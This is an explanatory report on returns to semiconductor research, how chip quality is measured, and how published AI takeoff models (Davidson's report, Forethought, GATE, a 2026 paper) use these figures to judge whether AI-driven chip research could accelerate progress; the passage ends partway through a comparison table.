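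The estimated return to research can depend heavily on whether the input is labour or spending. *GATE* starts with a λ of 0.4 for human labour and multiplies it by 0.35 to get an exponent of 0.14, because it assumes that labour grows less than proportionally with spending. It does not reduce β in the same way. Its published r of 5.2 is therefore the return to labour, and the return to research spending in the model is only 0.14/0.0769, or 1.8. But the baseline study's r of 5 is already a return to spending, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort as spending divided by wages. Applying *GATE*'s discount to such an estimate would count the less than proportional growth in labour twice.

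We can use budgets from a single year to work out what the 7% assumption requires, though not to measure a trend. Graduate wages rose by about 3.3% a year between 1995 and 2015. If they kept rising at that rate, research budgets had to grow by about 10.3% a year for effort to grow by 7%, and the five companies would have spent about $16 billion in 2014. Their research effort grew by only 4.3% a year if they actually spent $20 billion in 2014, and by 9.7% if they spent $13 billion.

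Even accurate figures for these five budgets would be a poor guide to research growth across the industry. Nvidia, AMD, TSMC and ASML became much more important during those eight years, so their research probably grew faster than the total. Intel accounts for nearly half of the 2022 sum, so the result would also depend heavily on one company. The 7% growth rate after 2014 is an extrapolation until someone extends the full series with the same firms and patent weights.

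### Causes of progress outside the research budgets

Public research is the clearest example of research that doesn't appear in the accounts of chipmakers and toolmakers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Sparking Innovation* (2020) estimates its effect in two steps, first from federal chip research to private chip research and then from private research to Moore's law. Company budgets already reflect public money to the extent that it works by encouraging companies to spend more. But companies also use discoveries made in universities and government laboratories. This work probably grew more slowly than the industry's own rapidly expanding research. If so, leaving it out makes r look too low.

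Leaving out design software probably has the opposite effect, making r look too high. The study's list consists of chip firms and equipment makers, so it omits the companies that sell design software. Those companies hardly existed in 1971. Some of their growth replaced programs that chipmakers used to write for themselves, but the rest was new effort. Leaving out research on wafers, coatings and gases could bias r either way, depending on whether that research grew faster or more slowly than research at the listed firms.

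**Spillovers from other sciences** also make r look too high. A discovery in another branch of materials science may improve chips without the chip industry spending anything on it. Bloom and colleagues point out that such help does not threaten their conclusion that chip researchers became less productive, because it would make those researchers seem more productive. But it does weaken the case for a high r, since without growing outside help, the same progress would have needed more chip research. The bias would run the other way only if other sciences helped more in the 1970s than later, and Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence for that.

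Production experience has a similar effect. As a factory makes more chips, its engineers find the causes of defects, and a larger share of the chips work. If experience provided 5 of the 35 percentage points of yearly growth, research would account for only 30, and r would be 4.4 instead of 5.1. Experience may contribute less than this to transistor counts, since it mainly makes a given chip cheaper. It would matter more for an r based on price-performance. Gains from experience would continue after AI took over the research, but they would depend on the number of chips produced, not the number of AI researchers.

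Research budgets pay for some capital equipment, so the figures already include part of it. But companies also develop new processes on production machines that their accounts may record as investment in factories. Advanced machines have become so expensive that this uncounted spending has probably grown faster than research budgets. If so, the estimate of r is too high, because the industry put more into each improvement than its research accounts show.

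The most interesting omission is better computers. Chip designers use computers to simulate circuits, and toolmakers use them to model light and chemical reactions. Research budgets include the cost of this computing, but dividing the budget by a wage treats spending on computers like spending on salaries. It doesn't account for how vastly more computing a dollar buys than it did in 1971.

Suppose that each doubling of chip quality made chip researchers 7% more productive by giving them better computers. With chips doubling in quality every two years, this would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to the growth of effective research effort, raising it from 6.8% to 10.3%. The return to the researchers' own work would then be 3.4, so the baseline estimate of 5.1 would overstate it.

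However, this correction may be unnecessary for the self-acceleration threshold. Better chips helped researchers improve chips throughout the period, so the historical record already includes a weak version of the chip-technology loop. AI researchers would also need simulations and design software. If better computers helped them as much as they helped humans, this feedback would continue as the number of AI researchers grew, and 5.1 would be the right figure to compare with 1. If AI researchers benefited less, the right figure would be between 3.4 and 5.1.

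## Which measure of chip progress should count as the output?

The ratio that gives r compares research effort, which depends on the choice of firms, with the growth of chip quality, which depends on how quality is measured. Bloom and colleagues measured it by transistors per chip, but AI developers need affordable calculations. The price of a calculation has sometimes fallen faster than transistor counts rose, and sometimes more slowly.

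### The value of r depends on the unit

Multiplying a measure by a constant doesn't change r, since chips improve at the same rate whether we count their price in dollars or cents. But raising a measure to a power does change r. If we redefine chip quality as the square of its old value, the new measure quadruples whenever the old one doubles, so it grows twice as fast. This doubles r, even though nothing about chips or research has changed.

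The value of r depends on whether transistor size is measured by area or by width. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that the area of a component on a chip shrank by a factor of about 400,000 between 1969 and 2014, or 28.7% a year. Dividing that rate by the 6.8% growth in research effort gives an r of 4.2. Because area is width squared, measuring width instead gives an improvement of 14.3% a year and an r of 2.1.

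Measuring chip quality by the number of times density has doubled is a stranger choice, and it lowers r to 1. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment from an American think tank, compares the 25 doublings since the early 1970s with a 25-fold rise in the number of researchers needed for each doubling. By this measure, quality and research effort would both have risen 25-fold.

The self-acceleration threshold moves with the unit, however. A threshold of 1 assumes that a fixed budget pays for AI researchers in proportion to H. If their number rises in proportion to H^k instead, the equation for the fully automated loop becomes

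growth rate of H = H^(kλ−β)

and progress accelerates if r is above 1/k. Squaring the measure of quality makes k equal to 1/2, so r doubles but the threshold rises from 1 to 2. If computing power per dollar grows in proportion to transistor density, k is 2 for transistor width, and the r of 2.1 has to beat a threshold of only 0.5.

We can compare r with 1 only if doubling the measure doubles the amount of AI research that the same money buys. The number of doublings in chip performance is far from meeting this condition, because each doubling lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers, however many doublings came before it.

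### Transistors, their size and their cost

The number of transistors on a chip is their density multiplied by the chip's area. Transistor counts grew about 6 percentage points a year faster than smaller components alone would explain. The extra growth came from larger chips and from layouts that packed circuits more tightly. A larger chip does more work, but it also uses more silicon and electricity, so its owner pays for much of the gain.

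Density avoids this problem but doesn't measure cost. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) calculates the cost of a transistor by multiplying the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon by the area each transistor takes up. For decades, the processing cost per square millimetre rose only slowly, because manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on). A new generation of technology that halved the area of a transistor therefore nearly halved its cost. The last move to larger wafers came around 2002. The industry planned another for about 2012, but it never happened.

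The effect is visible in figures Intel gave its shareholders in 2015. Between 2002 and 2014, the area per transistor fell to 4% of its starting level, an improvement of 26.8% a year, but the cost of processing each square millimetre rose 2.5-fold. Cost per transistor therefore fell only to 11% of its starting level, an improvement of 18.4% a year.

Intel had an interest in showing steady progress, and Flamm finds it puzzling that the reported area shrank by exactly the same percentage in five successive generations. By contrast, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which pay others to make their chips, all complained publicly that their manufacturing costs had stopped falling or were falling more slowly. Nvidia and AMD skipped the generation that arrived around 2012 and waited five years between new manufacturing technologies for their graphics chips.

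Part of the disagreement is about which costs to include. Intel's figures cover only silicon processing, not design. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. Design costs matter greatly for a chip that sells in small numbers, but $270 million spread over a million AI chips is $270 each.

### The speed of a single program

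Until about 2004, smaller transistors also made chips faster. Under a rule called Dennard scaling, making transistors 30% shorter let them switch 40% faster and use half the power. Then the rule broke down, and faster chips became too hot to cool cheaply.

Flamm measured the consequences using standard test programs that Intel's desktop processors run one at a time. Speed on the whole-number tests rose by 58% a year in the late 1990s, 33% in the early 2000s and 17% from 2005 to 2016. As continuous rates, these are 46%, 29% and 16%. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2015, they average about 27% a year.

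Chipmakers responded to the heat problem by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. AI programs divide unusually well because they consist largely of multiplications that can run at the same time. Single-program speed therefore understates what AI gained from newer chips. That speed would matter more if AI researchers had many steps that they could only do in sequence.

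### Why price indexes disagree

A price index is meant to track the cost of a chip of constant quality. If that cost halves, a dollar buys twice as much quality, so the index should measure exactly what matters for the feedback loop. But the cost is hard to measure because chipmakers keep replacing their products with better ones.

The official US price index for processors compares each model's price with its own earlier price. If Intel introduces a better chip at the old chip's price and leaves the old chip's price unchanged, buyers get more for their money, but the index doesn't move. Byrne and colleagues show that Intel increasingly left the list prices of existing models unchanged. It cut the price of every desktop model introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but did so for only about a fifth of those introduced after 2009.

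Byrne and colleagues therefore estimated statistically how price depends on performance, so that they could compare new chips with old ones. They found that the price of constant performance fell by 42% a year between 2009 and 2013, while the official index fell by 6%. As continuous rates, these declines are 54% and 6%. If research effort grew by 6.8% a year, r is 8.0 using the first rate and 0.9 using the second, even though both cover the same company's chips in the same four years. Adjusting for general inflation would raise the 0.9 to just over 1.

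Flamm disagrees with the faster estimate. In Flamm's index, price depends on technical features such as clock rate, the number of cores and the amount of memory on the chip, and the fall in prices slows sharply. Flamm argues that these features affect what a chip costs to make as well as how it performs, so leaving them out distorts the result. Byrne and colleagues object that an index built on technical features misses real gains, because clock rates stopped rising after 2004 while performance kept rising.

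A cruder calculation avoids the statistical dispute. Byrne and colleagues report that between 2004 and 2013, performance on tests that use all of a chip's cores rose by 29% a year, while the average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year. Together, these figures imply that performance per dollar improved at a continuously compounded rate of 37% a year. Flamm measured slightly slower performance growth on similar tests, which would lower the rate to 34%. The official index therefore probably missed most of the progress, unless Intel's list prices had little to do with what customers paid.

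Even a perfect price index would reflect changes in profit margins. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on processors shrank substantially during a period in the 1990s when prices were falling very fast. Buyers benefited, but cutting markups takes no research, and markups can't keep falling indefinitely.

Another problem with official figures for the whole industry is that they combine processors with every other kind of chip. According to the *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Manufacturing* from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, American semiconductor prices fell by a factor of 83 between 1987 and 2017, or 14.7% a year. That rate would put r at roughly 2.

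### Calculations per dollar

A more direct measure is the number of calculations a machine can do divided by its cost. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) estimates this for machines from hand-operated calculators to modern computers. The inflation-adjusted price of computing power fell by 50.7% a year between 1969 and 2005. From 1982 to 2001, performance grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law implies, because chips were gaining speed as well as transistors.

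Official computer prices fell less than half as fast, partly because a computer contains much more than a processor. Nordhaus cites an $809 Dell computer from 2005 that contained a $218 Intel processor. The remaining $591 paid for disk drives, software, assembly and other things whose prices had fallen much more slowly.

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) extend the record for general-purpose processors (CPUs) to 2022. They also cover graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once and perform most AI work. Their growth rates use base-10 logarithms, so we multiply by 2.303 to get continuous rates. The "8%" they give for GPUs after 2015 is 18.8% a year as a continuous rate.

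After this conversion, the cost of computing on CPUs fell by 45% a year from 2000 to 2005, 21% a year from 2005 to 2015 and 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. For GPUs, Coyle and Hampton use a standard measure of computing speed, floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), with 32-bit numbers. FLOP/s per dollar rose by 32.8% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 18.8% a year from 2015 to 2022.

FLOP/s per watt would be the better measure if electricity rather than money limited the number of AI researchers. Dennard scaling implies that each generation raised the number of calculations per unit of energy 2.8-fold, since transistors switched 1.4 times as fast on half the power. Given the timing of Intel's generations, that would be about 41% a year from 1971 to 2004. While the rule held, this gain took no extra engineering. Since then, engineers have had to do more to improve efficiency, such as adding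 circuits that switch off idle parts of the chip.

### The results side by side

A fair comparison divides each growth rate by the growth in research effort over the same years, but data on effort are scarce. For 1971–2014, the baseline growth in effort is 6.8% a year. For periods between 1995 and 2015, the table gives a range, from about 6.8% a year at Intel, after adjusting its budget for wages, to 10.5% a year at TSMC and the toolmakers. Both figures are averages over some twenty years, so r is less certain for the shortest periods. After 2015, we have only an assumed 7% a year.

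The row for computing power per dollar uses Nordhaus's series up to 2005 and the CPU series after that. The two match only roughly, because Nordhaus priced whole computers rather than CPUs alone.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Growth in research effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Transistor density | 1969–2014 | 29% | 6.8% | 4.2 |
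| Computing power per dollar | 1971–2014 | 44% | 6.8% | 6.5 |
| Calculations per watt (in theory) | 1971–2004 | 41% | 6.8% | about 6 |
| Transistors per dollar, Intel | 2002–2014 | 18% | 6.8–10.5% | 1.8–2.7 |
| Single-program speed, Intel | 1995–2015 | 27% | 6.8–10.5% | 2.6–4.0 |
| Quality per dollar, Byrne and colleagues' index | 2009–2013 | 54% | 6.8–10.5% | 5.2–8.0 |
| Quality per dollar, official processor index | 2009–2013 | 6% | 6.8–10.5% | 0.6–0.9 |
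| GPU FLOP/s per dollar | 2006–2015 | 33% | 6.8–10.5% | 3.1–4.8 |
| GPU FLOP/s per dollar | 2015–2022 | 19% | 7% (assumed) | 2.7 |
| CPU performance per dollar | 2015–2022 | 3% | 7% (assumed) | 0.5 |

For any other measure, r is above 1 if the measure doubles faster than research effort. Effort doubles every 10.2 years at 6.8% annual growth, or every 6.6 years if it grew by 10.5% a year. Transistor counts double in two years and GPU FLOP/s per dollar in less than four, even at its slower recent pace, so r is above 1 for both measures at either growth rate.

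Only two rows have an r below 1. One uses the official processor index, which probably missed most of the improvement. The other, the CPU result, depends heavily on one of four sets of tests. In that set, the cost of computing rose by 14% a year, perhaps because of demand for powerful machines and pandemic chip shortages. The other three sets average 9% a year, which gives an r of 1.3.

The CPU figure also compares progress in one product with the research of an entire industry. If companies moved engineers from CPUs to AI chips, CPUs would improve more slowly even if research were as productive as ever. GPU progress may overstate the returns to research because GPUs received a growing share of the industry's research effort.

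### Larger chips that use more power

A measure of chip progress can rise simply because chips get bigger, as two of Nvidia's AI chips show. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the GB300, which began selling in 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016. That is growth of 59% a year. But the GB300 also costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose only 37-fold, or 40% a year.

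The newer chip also uses up to 1,400 watts, compared with 300 for the older one. Performance per watt rose about 43-fold, or 42% a year. Dividing by either price or power removes nearly a third of the yearly growth in performance per chip.

A manufacturer can join two pieces of silicon in one package, as Nvidia does in the GB300, and sell the result as a single chip with twice the transistors. This can be useful because the two halves exchange data quickly, but the buyer pays for twice as much silicon and has to power and cool it. Doubling the count again this way would take four pieces. Measures per dollar and per watt leave out most of this apparent progress, while transistors per chip includes all of it.

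### Shorter numbers

Dividing by price doesn't remove another temporary source of growth, the switch to shorter numbers. Computers store numbers as strings of bits, each a 0 or a 1. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. AI models often work well with less precise numbers, so chipmakers have added circuits for 16-bit, 8-bit and eventually 4-bit arithmetic. Halving the length of the numbers usually lets a chip designed for them do at least twice as many operations per second.

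Cutting each number from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and gives at least an eightfold gain. An eightfold gain spread over ten years adds 21 percentage points to yearly growth. Only two more halvings are possible, since they would leave each number with a single bit, and a model may stop working properly before then.

To adjust for this, Epoch AI counts bit-operations, meaning the number of operations multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used. A chip that does 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second and one that does 400 trillion 4-bit operations a second both score 1,600 trillion bit-operations a second.

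The choice of measure makes a large difference when comparing the P100 with the GB300. Epoch AI's 37-fold gain per dollar is measured in bit-operations, which weight each operation by the number of bits it uses. The P100 does twice as many 16-bit operations as 32-bit ones, so its score is the same for either, while the GB300 scores highest with 4-bit numbers. Counting operations instead makes the gain four times as large if we start from the P100's 16-bit speed, and eight times as large if we start from its 32-bit speed.

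| What we count, 2016–2025 | Gain per dollar | Growth per year | r if effort grew 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, 32-bit then 4-bit | 296-fold | 63% | 9.0 |
| Operations, 16-bit then 4-bit | 148-fold | 56% | 7.9 |
| Bit-operations | 37-fold | 40% | 5.7 |

The larger gains are real for AI work that 4-bit numbers handle as well as longer ones. A developer in 2025 could run many more copies of such a system than you would expect from the count of bit-operations. But an r estimated from these gains is a poor guide to the future, because there are almost no shorter formats left to switch to. The gains also came partly from AI research, which found ways to make models work with coarse numbers, and not only from chip research.

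Bit-operations are therefore the safer basis for a forecast, though using shorter numbers can still raise a chip's score. A circuit that multiplies numbers half as long needs only about a quarter of the area, so a chip may manage more than twice as many operations. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar, measured in bit-operations, has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, though the AI investment boom makes those years unusual.

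### What a doubling of FLOP/s per dollar buys

With number formats held constant, FLOP/s per dollar is the measure closest to what matters for the loop, because running one copy of an AI system takes a certain number of operations per second. The match is less close in practice because published figures give a chip's theoretical peak. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, a current series for AI chips, uses the peak for 32-bit numbers, although most AI training now uses shorter ones. Real programs also leave much of a chip idle while it waits for data. Meta reported using 38–43% of the peak when it trained its Llama 3.1 language model.

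The gap between peak and actual performance would lower r only if it widened. If the usable share of the peak halved over ten years, actual performance would grow 6.9 percentage points a year more slowly than peak performance. With research effort growing by 7% a year, that would lower r by about 1.

Our World in Data also counts only the purchase price, leaving out electricity, cooling and buildings. This would matter if performance per dollar rose much faster than performance per watt, because running costs would then make up a growing share of the total cost. Between the P100 and the GB300, the two rose at nearly the same rate.

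The purchase price depends on who is buying. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because the figures use what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while other companies pay Nvidia's selling price, which includes a large profit. If Nvidia halved its prices, its chips' FLOP/s per dollar would double and AI developers could afford twice as many of them, without any advance in chip technology.

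## What have published models estimated, and do the estimates clear the threshold?

Forecasting the chip-technology loop requires a measure of research effort and a measure of chip quality. Four analyses published since 2023 have chosen such measures, and each starts from an r of about 5, far above the self-acceleration threshold of 1, but they treat that number differently. One gives acceleration only a 65% chance, one adds a ceiling on chip quality that more than halves r, and one concludes that AI would have to do only a fifth of chip research for progress to accelerate.

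### Davidson's figure of 5.2

Tom Davidson made the earliest of these estimates in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to estimate the time between AI being able to do 20% of the world's paid mental work and being able to do all of it. That depends partly on how quickly chips improve as more money, and later more AI, goes into chip research.

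Davidson used the cumulative definition of r and measured chip quality in FLOP/s per dollar. For the input, Davidson took research spending from Bloom and colleagues' narrow series, with toolmakers included, adjusted it for inflation and extrapolated it beyond the end of the data. The output figures for 1970, 2008 and 2018 came from an earlier forecast of AI progress, and the GPU figures came from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*. Dividing output growth by input growth gives four values of r.

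| Period | r | Growth of FLOP/s per dollar per year | Growth of cumulative research per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008 to 2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 1970 to 2018 (whole period) | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 2006 to 2022 (GPUs only) | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson chose the GPU figure as the best guess for the present. It could be too low if the higher returns of earlier decades came back, or too high if returns had kept falling. The 28% looks reliable. Epoch AI cites a 2017 study by Su and colleagues in which GPU speed, unadjusted for price, doubled every 2.4 years, or 29% a year. The 5.4% is less certain, because the research data end in 2014 and half of the GPU period comes after that. If cumulative research grew by 7% a year instead, r would be 4.0.

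Two of Davidson's choices make the 5.2 hard to compare with the 5.1 from transistor counts. One was to adjust spending for inflation rather than for American graduates' wages, which rose roughly one percentage point a year faster than consumer prices. Measured against wages, research effort grew by about 4.4% a year, not 5.4%, which raises Davidson's r to about 6.4.

The other choice is to count cumulative research instead of each year's. Yearly spending grew by about 4% a year after 2000. The cumulative total grew faster, because budgets had grown faster in earlier decades and the total's growth had not yet slowed to match. Using yearly spending would have given an r of 7 (28% divided by 4%).

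Under the cumulative definition, hardware progress also responds slowly to a surge in funding. Davidson guessed that once governments and companies realised how much AI could earn, hardware research budgets might grow by 17% a year. ASML's and Nvidia's had grown by 17% and 19% a year between 2016 and 2021, and American defence research had grown by 15% a year in the 1950s. But cumulative research would start out growing at only 4% a year, and after ten years of 17% budget growth it would be growing by about 11%. With an r of 5.2, FLOP/s per dollar would then be growing by about 55% a year. If cumulative research grew as fast as budgets, the figure would be 88%, a doubling every nine months.

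Davidson put this estimate into a larger simulation of software, hardware and the economy. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 12 years on Davidson's best guesses if only people do the research, and about 5 years if AI takes over tasks as it becomes able to. When the simulation draws its inputs at random from the ranges Davidson thought plausible, the median is about 3 years, and one run in ten takes less than 0.8 years. These results combine all the feedback loops, so they are weak evidence about chips alone. The simulation also lowers r as chips approach physical limits and leaves out delays in putting new AI to use.

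### Objections to the takeoff model

Most published criticism concerns parts of the model other than r. In its code, the computing power needed to automate the easiest tasks depends on the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation. If training an AI to do the hardest tasks takes a thousand times more computing power than we thought, but the requirement for 20% automation stays the same, the code lowers the requirement for the easiest tasks. The investment boom that follows 6% automation then arrives about two and a half years sooner. This is odd, since we have learned nothing about easy tasks. Davidson has suggested in defence that if tasks lie close together in difficulty above the 20% mark, they probably do below it as well.

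A broader complaint is that the report carefully justifies its parameter values but gives much less support for how the parts of the model fit together. Without that support, a simulated date is only a consequence of the equations. Davidson did anticipate one such problem, that automation creates new kinds of work AI can't yet do, and proposed including those tasks when estimating the computing needed for full automation. But which new tasks appear depends on how automation unfolds, so a user would have to forecast much of what the model is meant to predict before running it.

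A comment on the LessWrong post *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* raises an objection that does affect hardware. It is about the model's "parallelization penalty", which is another name for λ. Davidson describes the penalty as the loss from many people working at once, but the formula applies it to all research, however it gets done. If AI made each chip researcher better without adding researchers, crowding would not increase, and the gain from AI could be proportional even if λ is below 1 for people. Progress would then accelerate whenever β is below 1, which is an easier test than λ/β above 1. If the objection is right, the model is too cautious about chips.

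### Why an r of 5 gives only a 65% chance

Forethought published two pieces on the chip-technology loop in March 2025, both using an r of about 5 from Davidson's report. It puts the chance that this loop would accelerate on its own at about 65%, which seems low given that the estimated r is five times the threshold.

The companion note by Davidson and colleagues shows how they got from one number to the other. They first adjust for the share of research that AI could take over. The historical figure covers all research inputs, including equipment and materials, and they assume that thinking makes up 60% of the total. If the physical inputs stay fixed, doubling the number of researchers multiplies total input by 2^0.6, or 1.52, so chip quality doubles 3 times instead of 5.

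They then raise r again, because better chips let a developer train more capable AI as well as run more copies. They guess that this roughly doubles r, to 6. The easiest improvements will be gone by the time AI takes over the research, which might bring r down to 4. They lower r further, without giving a number, because some experts think the present kind of chip is near its limits. They still expect r to be "comfortably above 1".

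The doubling for more capable AI is the least certain step, because no data on chip research could show it. Leaving it out while keeping the other reductions gives an r of about 2, which would still be above the threshold.

Uncertainty about the value of r can't explain the 65% on its own. Suppose the possible values followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 4. For r to have a 35% chance of being below 1, the curve would have to be so wide that r also had about a one-in-six chance of being above 140. Davidson's historical estimates range only from 4.3 to 7.1.

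The missing 35% therefore has to come mostly from the chance that the historical figure doesn't apply to AI. Davidson and colleagues mention two ways this could happen. More computing power might not make AI much more intelligent, or more intelligence might not help much with research because people have already run into obstacles that thinking can't remove. In either case, r could drop below 1 even if the historical estimate were accurate.

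The same worry is why they give chips and software together only a 75% chance of accelerating. They give software alone a 50% chance. If the two loops were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one of them accelerated, and the combined chance would be higher still because two loops too weak to accelerate alone could do so together. But whatever stops one loop from accelerating would probably weaken the other.

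All these percentages are rough judgements rather than calculated results. They leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower than 65%.

### The ceiling in GATE

*GATE* contains a full equation for hardware progress, so it might seem the easiest model to convert. But its r of 5.2 for labour, or 1.8 for research spending, leaves out part of the equation, which in full reads

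growth rate of H = θ × Λ(H) × I^0.14 × H^(−0.0769)

I is yearly spending on hardware research, and θ is a constant. Λ(H) is a brake that slows progress as chips approach the best possible quality, H_max:

Λ(H) = log(H_max / H) / log(H_max / H at the start)

The factor Λ slows progress as chips approach the limit, falling from 1 at the start to 0 at the limit. The default limit, H_max, is 100,000 times the quality of a current AI chip, so after a thousandfold improvement Λ is 0.4, and progress is 60% slower than it would be without a limit.

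A brake that tightens as chips improve has the same effect as a higher difficulty exponent. Differentiating the logarithm of the equation shows that the total is

β = 0.0769 + 1 / ln(H_max / H)

If the limit is 100,000 times today's quality, the second term is 0.087, which more than doubles β from the start. The return to labour falls from 5.2 to 2.4, and the return to spending from 1.8 to 0.85, which is below the threshold.

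The table repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest limits that *GATE* allows and for Forethought's rough estimate that the current kind of chip could improve a hundredfold. The last column gives the point at which r for labour falls to 1.

| Highest possible chip quality, compared with today's | r for labour | r for spending | Improvement before acceleration ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5.2 | 1.8 | never ends |
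| 10 million times | 2.9 | 1.0 | 450,000-fold |
| 100,000 times (default) | 2.4 | 0.85 | 4,500-fold |
| 1,000 times | 1.8 | 0.63 | 45-fold |
| 100 times (Forethought) | 1.4 | 0.48 | 4.5-fold |

The labour column is the right one for the chip-technology loop because twice the computing power runs twice as many AI researchers, whereas a bigger budget may not bring in proportionally more human researchers.

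However, *GATE* doesn't include AI researchers in its equation for hardware research, so 2.4 is only what the equation would imply if we added them. The model measures research in dollars, and a dollar of research counts as the same input however good chips are. Better chips speed up hardware research only indirectly, by making the economy richer and its research budgets larger. *GATE* therefore has no r for the direct loop.

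The calculation may also be too pessimistic. The model takes its difficulty exponent from Davidson's historical r and then adds the ceiling. If physical limits had already started to slow chip progress before 2022, the historical r would include some of that slowdown, and the model would count it twice. The brake's logarithmic shape is also a convenient assumption that no data support. If the limit had no effect until chips were close to it, r would stay near 5 for much longer.

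The labour exponent, λ = 0.4, also has an unusual source. Erdil and colleagues estimated it from people's work on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good data on its development, so it is evidence about one piece of software and not directly about chips. In the model without a ceiling, the value of λ doesn't affect r, because the model sets β to λ divided by 5.2. With a ceiling it does, because β has a second term that doesn't shrink when λ does. If λ were 0.2, the default limit would give an r of 1.6 instead of 2.4.

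### How much of the research does AI have to do?

The models so far compare r with 1 as though AI did all the research. Research departments will automate gradually, and a 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues gives a condition for that case. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if each sector's automation share multiplied by its returns, summed across sectors, exceeds 1.

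We can derive the condition for chips alone from the equation for progress. Let f be the automation share, the fraction of research tasks that AI does, and suppose that AI and people combine like this:

E = (AI researchers)^f × (human researchers)^(1−f)

With a constant budget, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to chip quality, while the number of people stays the same. Research effort then rises as H^f, and the growth rate becomes

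growth rate of H = H^(fλ−β)

Progress accelerates if fλ is larger than β, or equivalently if f × r is above 1. The paper uses an r of 5 for hardware, so automating more than 20% of hardware research is enough.

Automating a small share of tasks is enough, as the case where λ is 1 and β is 0.2 shows. When chips double in quality, the number of AI researchers doubles. With a fifth of the tasks automated, this raises total effort by about 15%, a factor of 2^0.2. The problems get harder by the same factor, so the two effects cancel exactly. If more than 20% of tasks are automated, effort grows faster than difficulty.

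Progress can still be slow after the threshold is passed. At 30% automation, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the infinite series of doublings takes 30 years in total, compared with 4.7 years under full automation. An industry just past the threshold would look much like one that had never reached it, and most of the acceleration would have to come from further automation.

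Other sectors lower the requirement. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so if chip quality grows at rate g_H and software efficiency at rate g_S, the number of AI researchers grows at their sum, G. When growth is steady, the extra effort in each sector just offsets its harder problems:

g_H = f_H × r_H × G

g_S = f_S × r_S × G

Adding the two lines gives

G = (f_H × r_H + f_S × r_S) × G

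Growth can be steady only if the bracket equals 1, and it accelerates if the bracket is larger. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 17% of both hardware and software research would be enough to bring the bracket to 1. Hardware contributes 0.17 × 5, or 0.85, so software must contribute the remaining 0.15, which implies a software r of about 0.9. If the same share of every sector is automated, 13% is enough. Hardware and software then contribute about 0.77, and the other sectors contribute the rest.

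This result thus depends mostly on chips. If r for hardware were 3, as spending by TSMC and its suppliers suggests, the share needed for hardware alone would rise from 20% to 33%. If r were 1.8, the share would be 56%.

The condition depends on two assumptions. The first is that investment grows with output, so that a richer economy keeps paying for more computing and research. The second is that AI and human work substitute smoothly for each other, as they do in the formula for E. At an automation share of 20%, a million times as many AI researchers would then raise total effort 16-fold, even with no more people or equipment. If the remaining human tasks were a bottleneck, as they partly are in Davidson's 2023 model, effort would level off long before that. In the 2026 paper's analysis of such bottlenecks, explosive growth still occurs if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

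In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. Software contributes 0.9, the r implied above, which is below the threshold of 1. Hardware has an r of 5, so it adds 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, and raises the total to 1.15. With a hardware r of 1.8, the total for the two would be only 0.99, and the outcome would depend on the other sectors. A small amount of automated chip research can therefore determine whether AI progress as a whole accelerates, but only when software is already close to the threshold.

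### Four models and one set of research data

Four analyses estimate an r of about 5, but they all depend on the research spending data that Bloom and colleagues collected, so they mostly don't confirm one another.

The 2026 paper takes its r directly from their study. Davidson combined their narrow series with GPU prices, and Forethought and *GATE* then used that result. Davidson is also an author of three of the four works, and Epoch AI, which built *GATE*, supplied the GPU data and programmed Davidson's 2023 simulation.

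Davidson and colleagues (2026) report that the number of hardware researchers grows by 7.4% a year, close to the 6.8% in the original study. However, they derived this figure from r instead of counting researchers. It corresponds to the 37% annual improvement in chips divided by an r of 5, so it can't be used as independent evidence for r.

The measures of chip quality are more independent, because transistor counts and GPU prices come from different sources and cover different periods. Both measures grew several times as fast as research effort. But the estimates of 5.1 and 5.2 are close partly by chance, since the wage adjustment raises Davidson's figure to 6.4.

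The table gives all estimates in terms of wage-adjusted research effort. The Forethought figure uses the same wage adjustment as Davidson's. The *GATE* figures include its default ceiling and apply to chips of today's quality. The last column is 1/r, the share of chip research that AI would have to do for the loop to accelerate by itself.

| Estimate | Source of r | Published r | r in common terms | Automation share needed |
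|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | Own research series, transistor counts | 5 | 5.1 | 20% |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Bloom and colleagues' narrow series, GPU prices | 5.2 | 6.4 | 16% |
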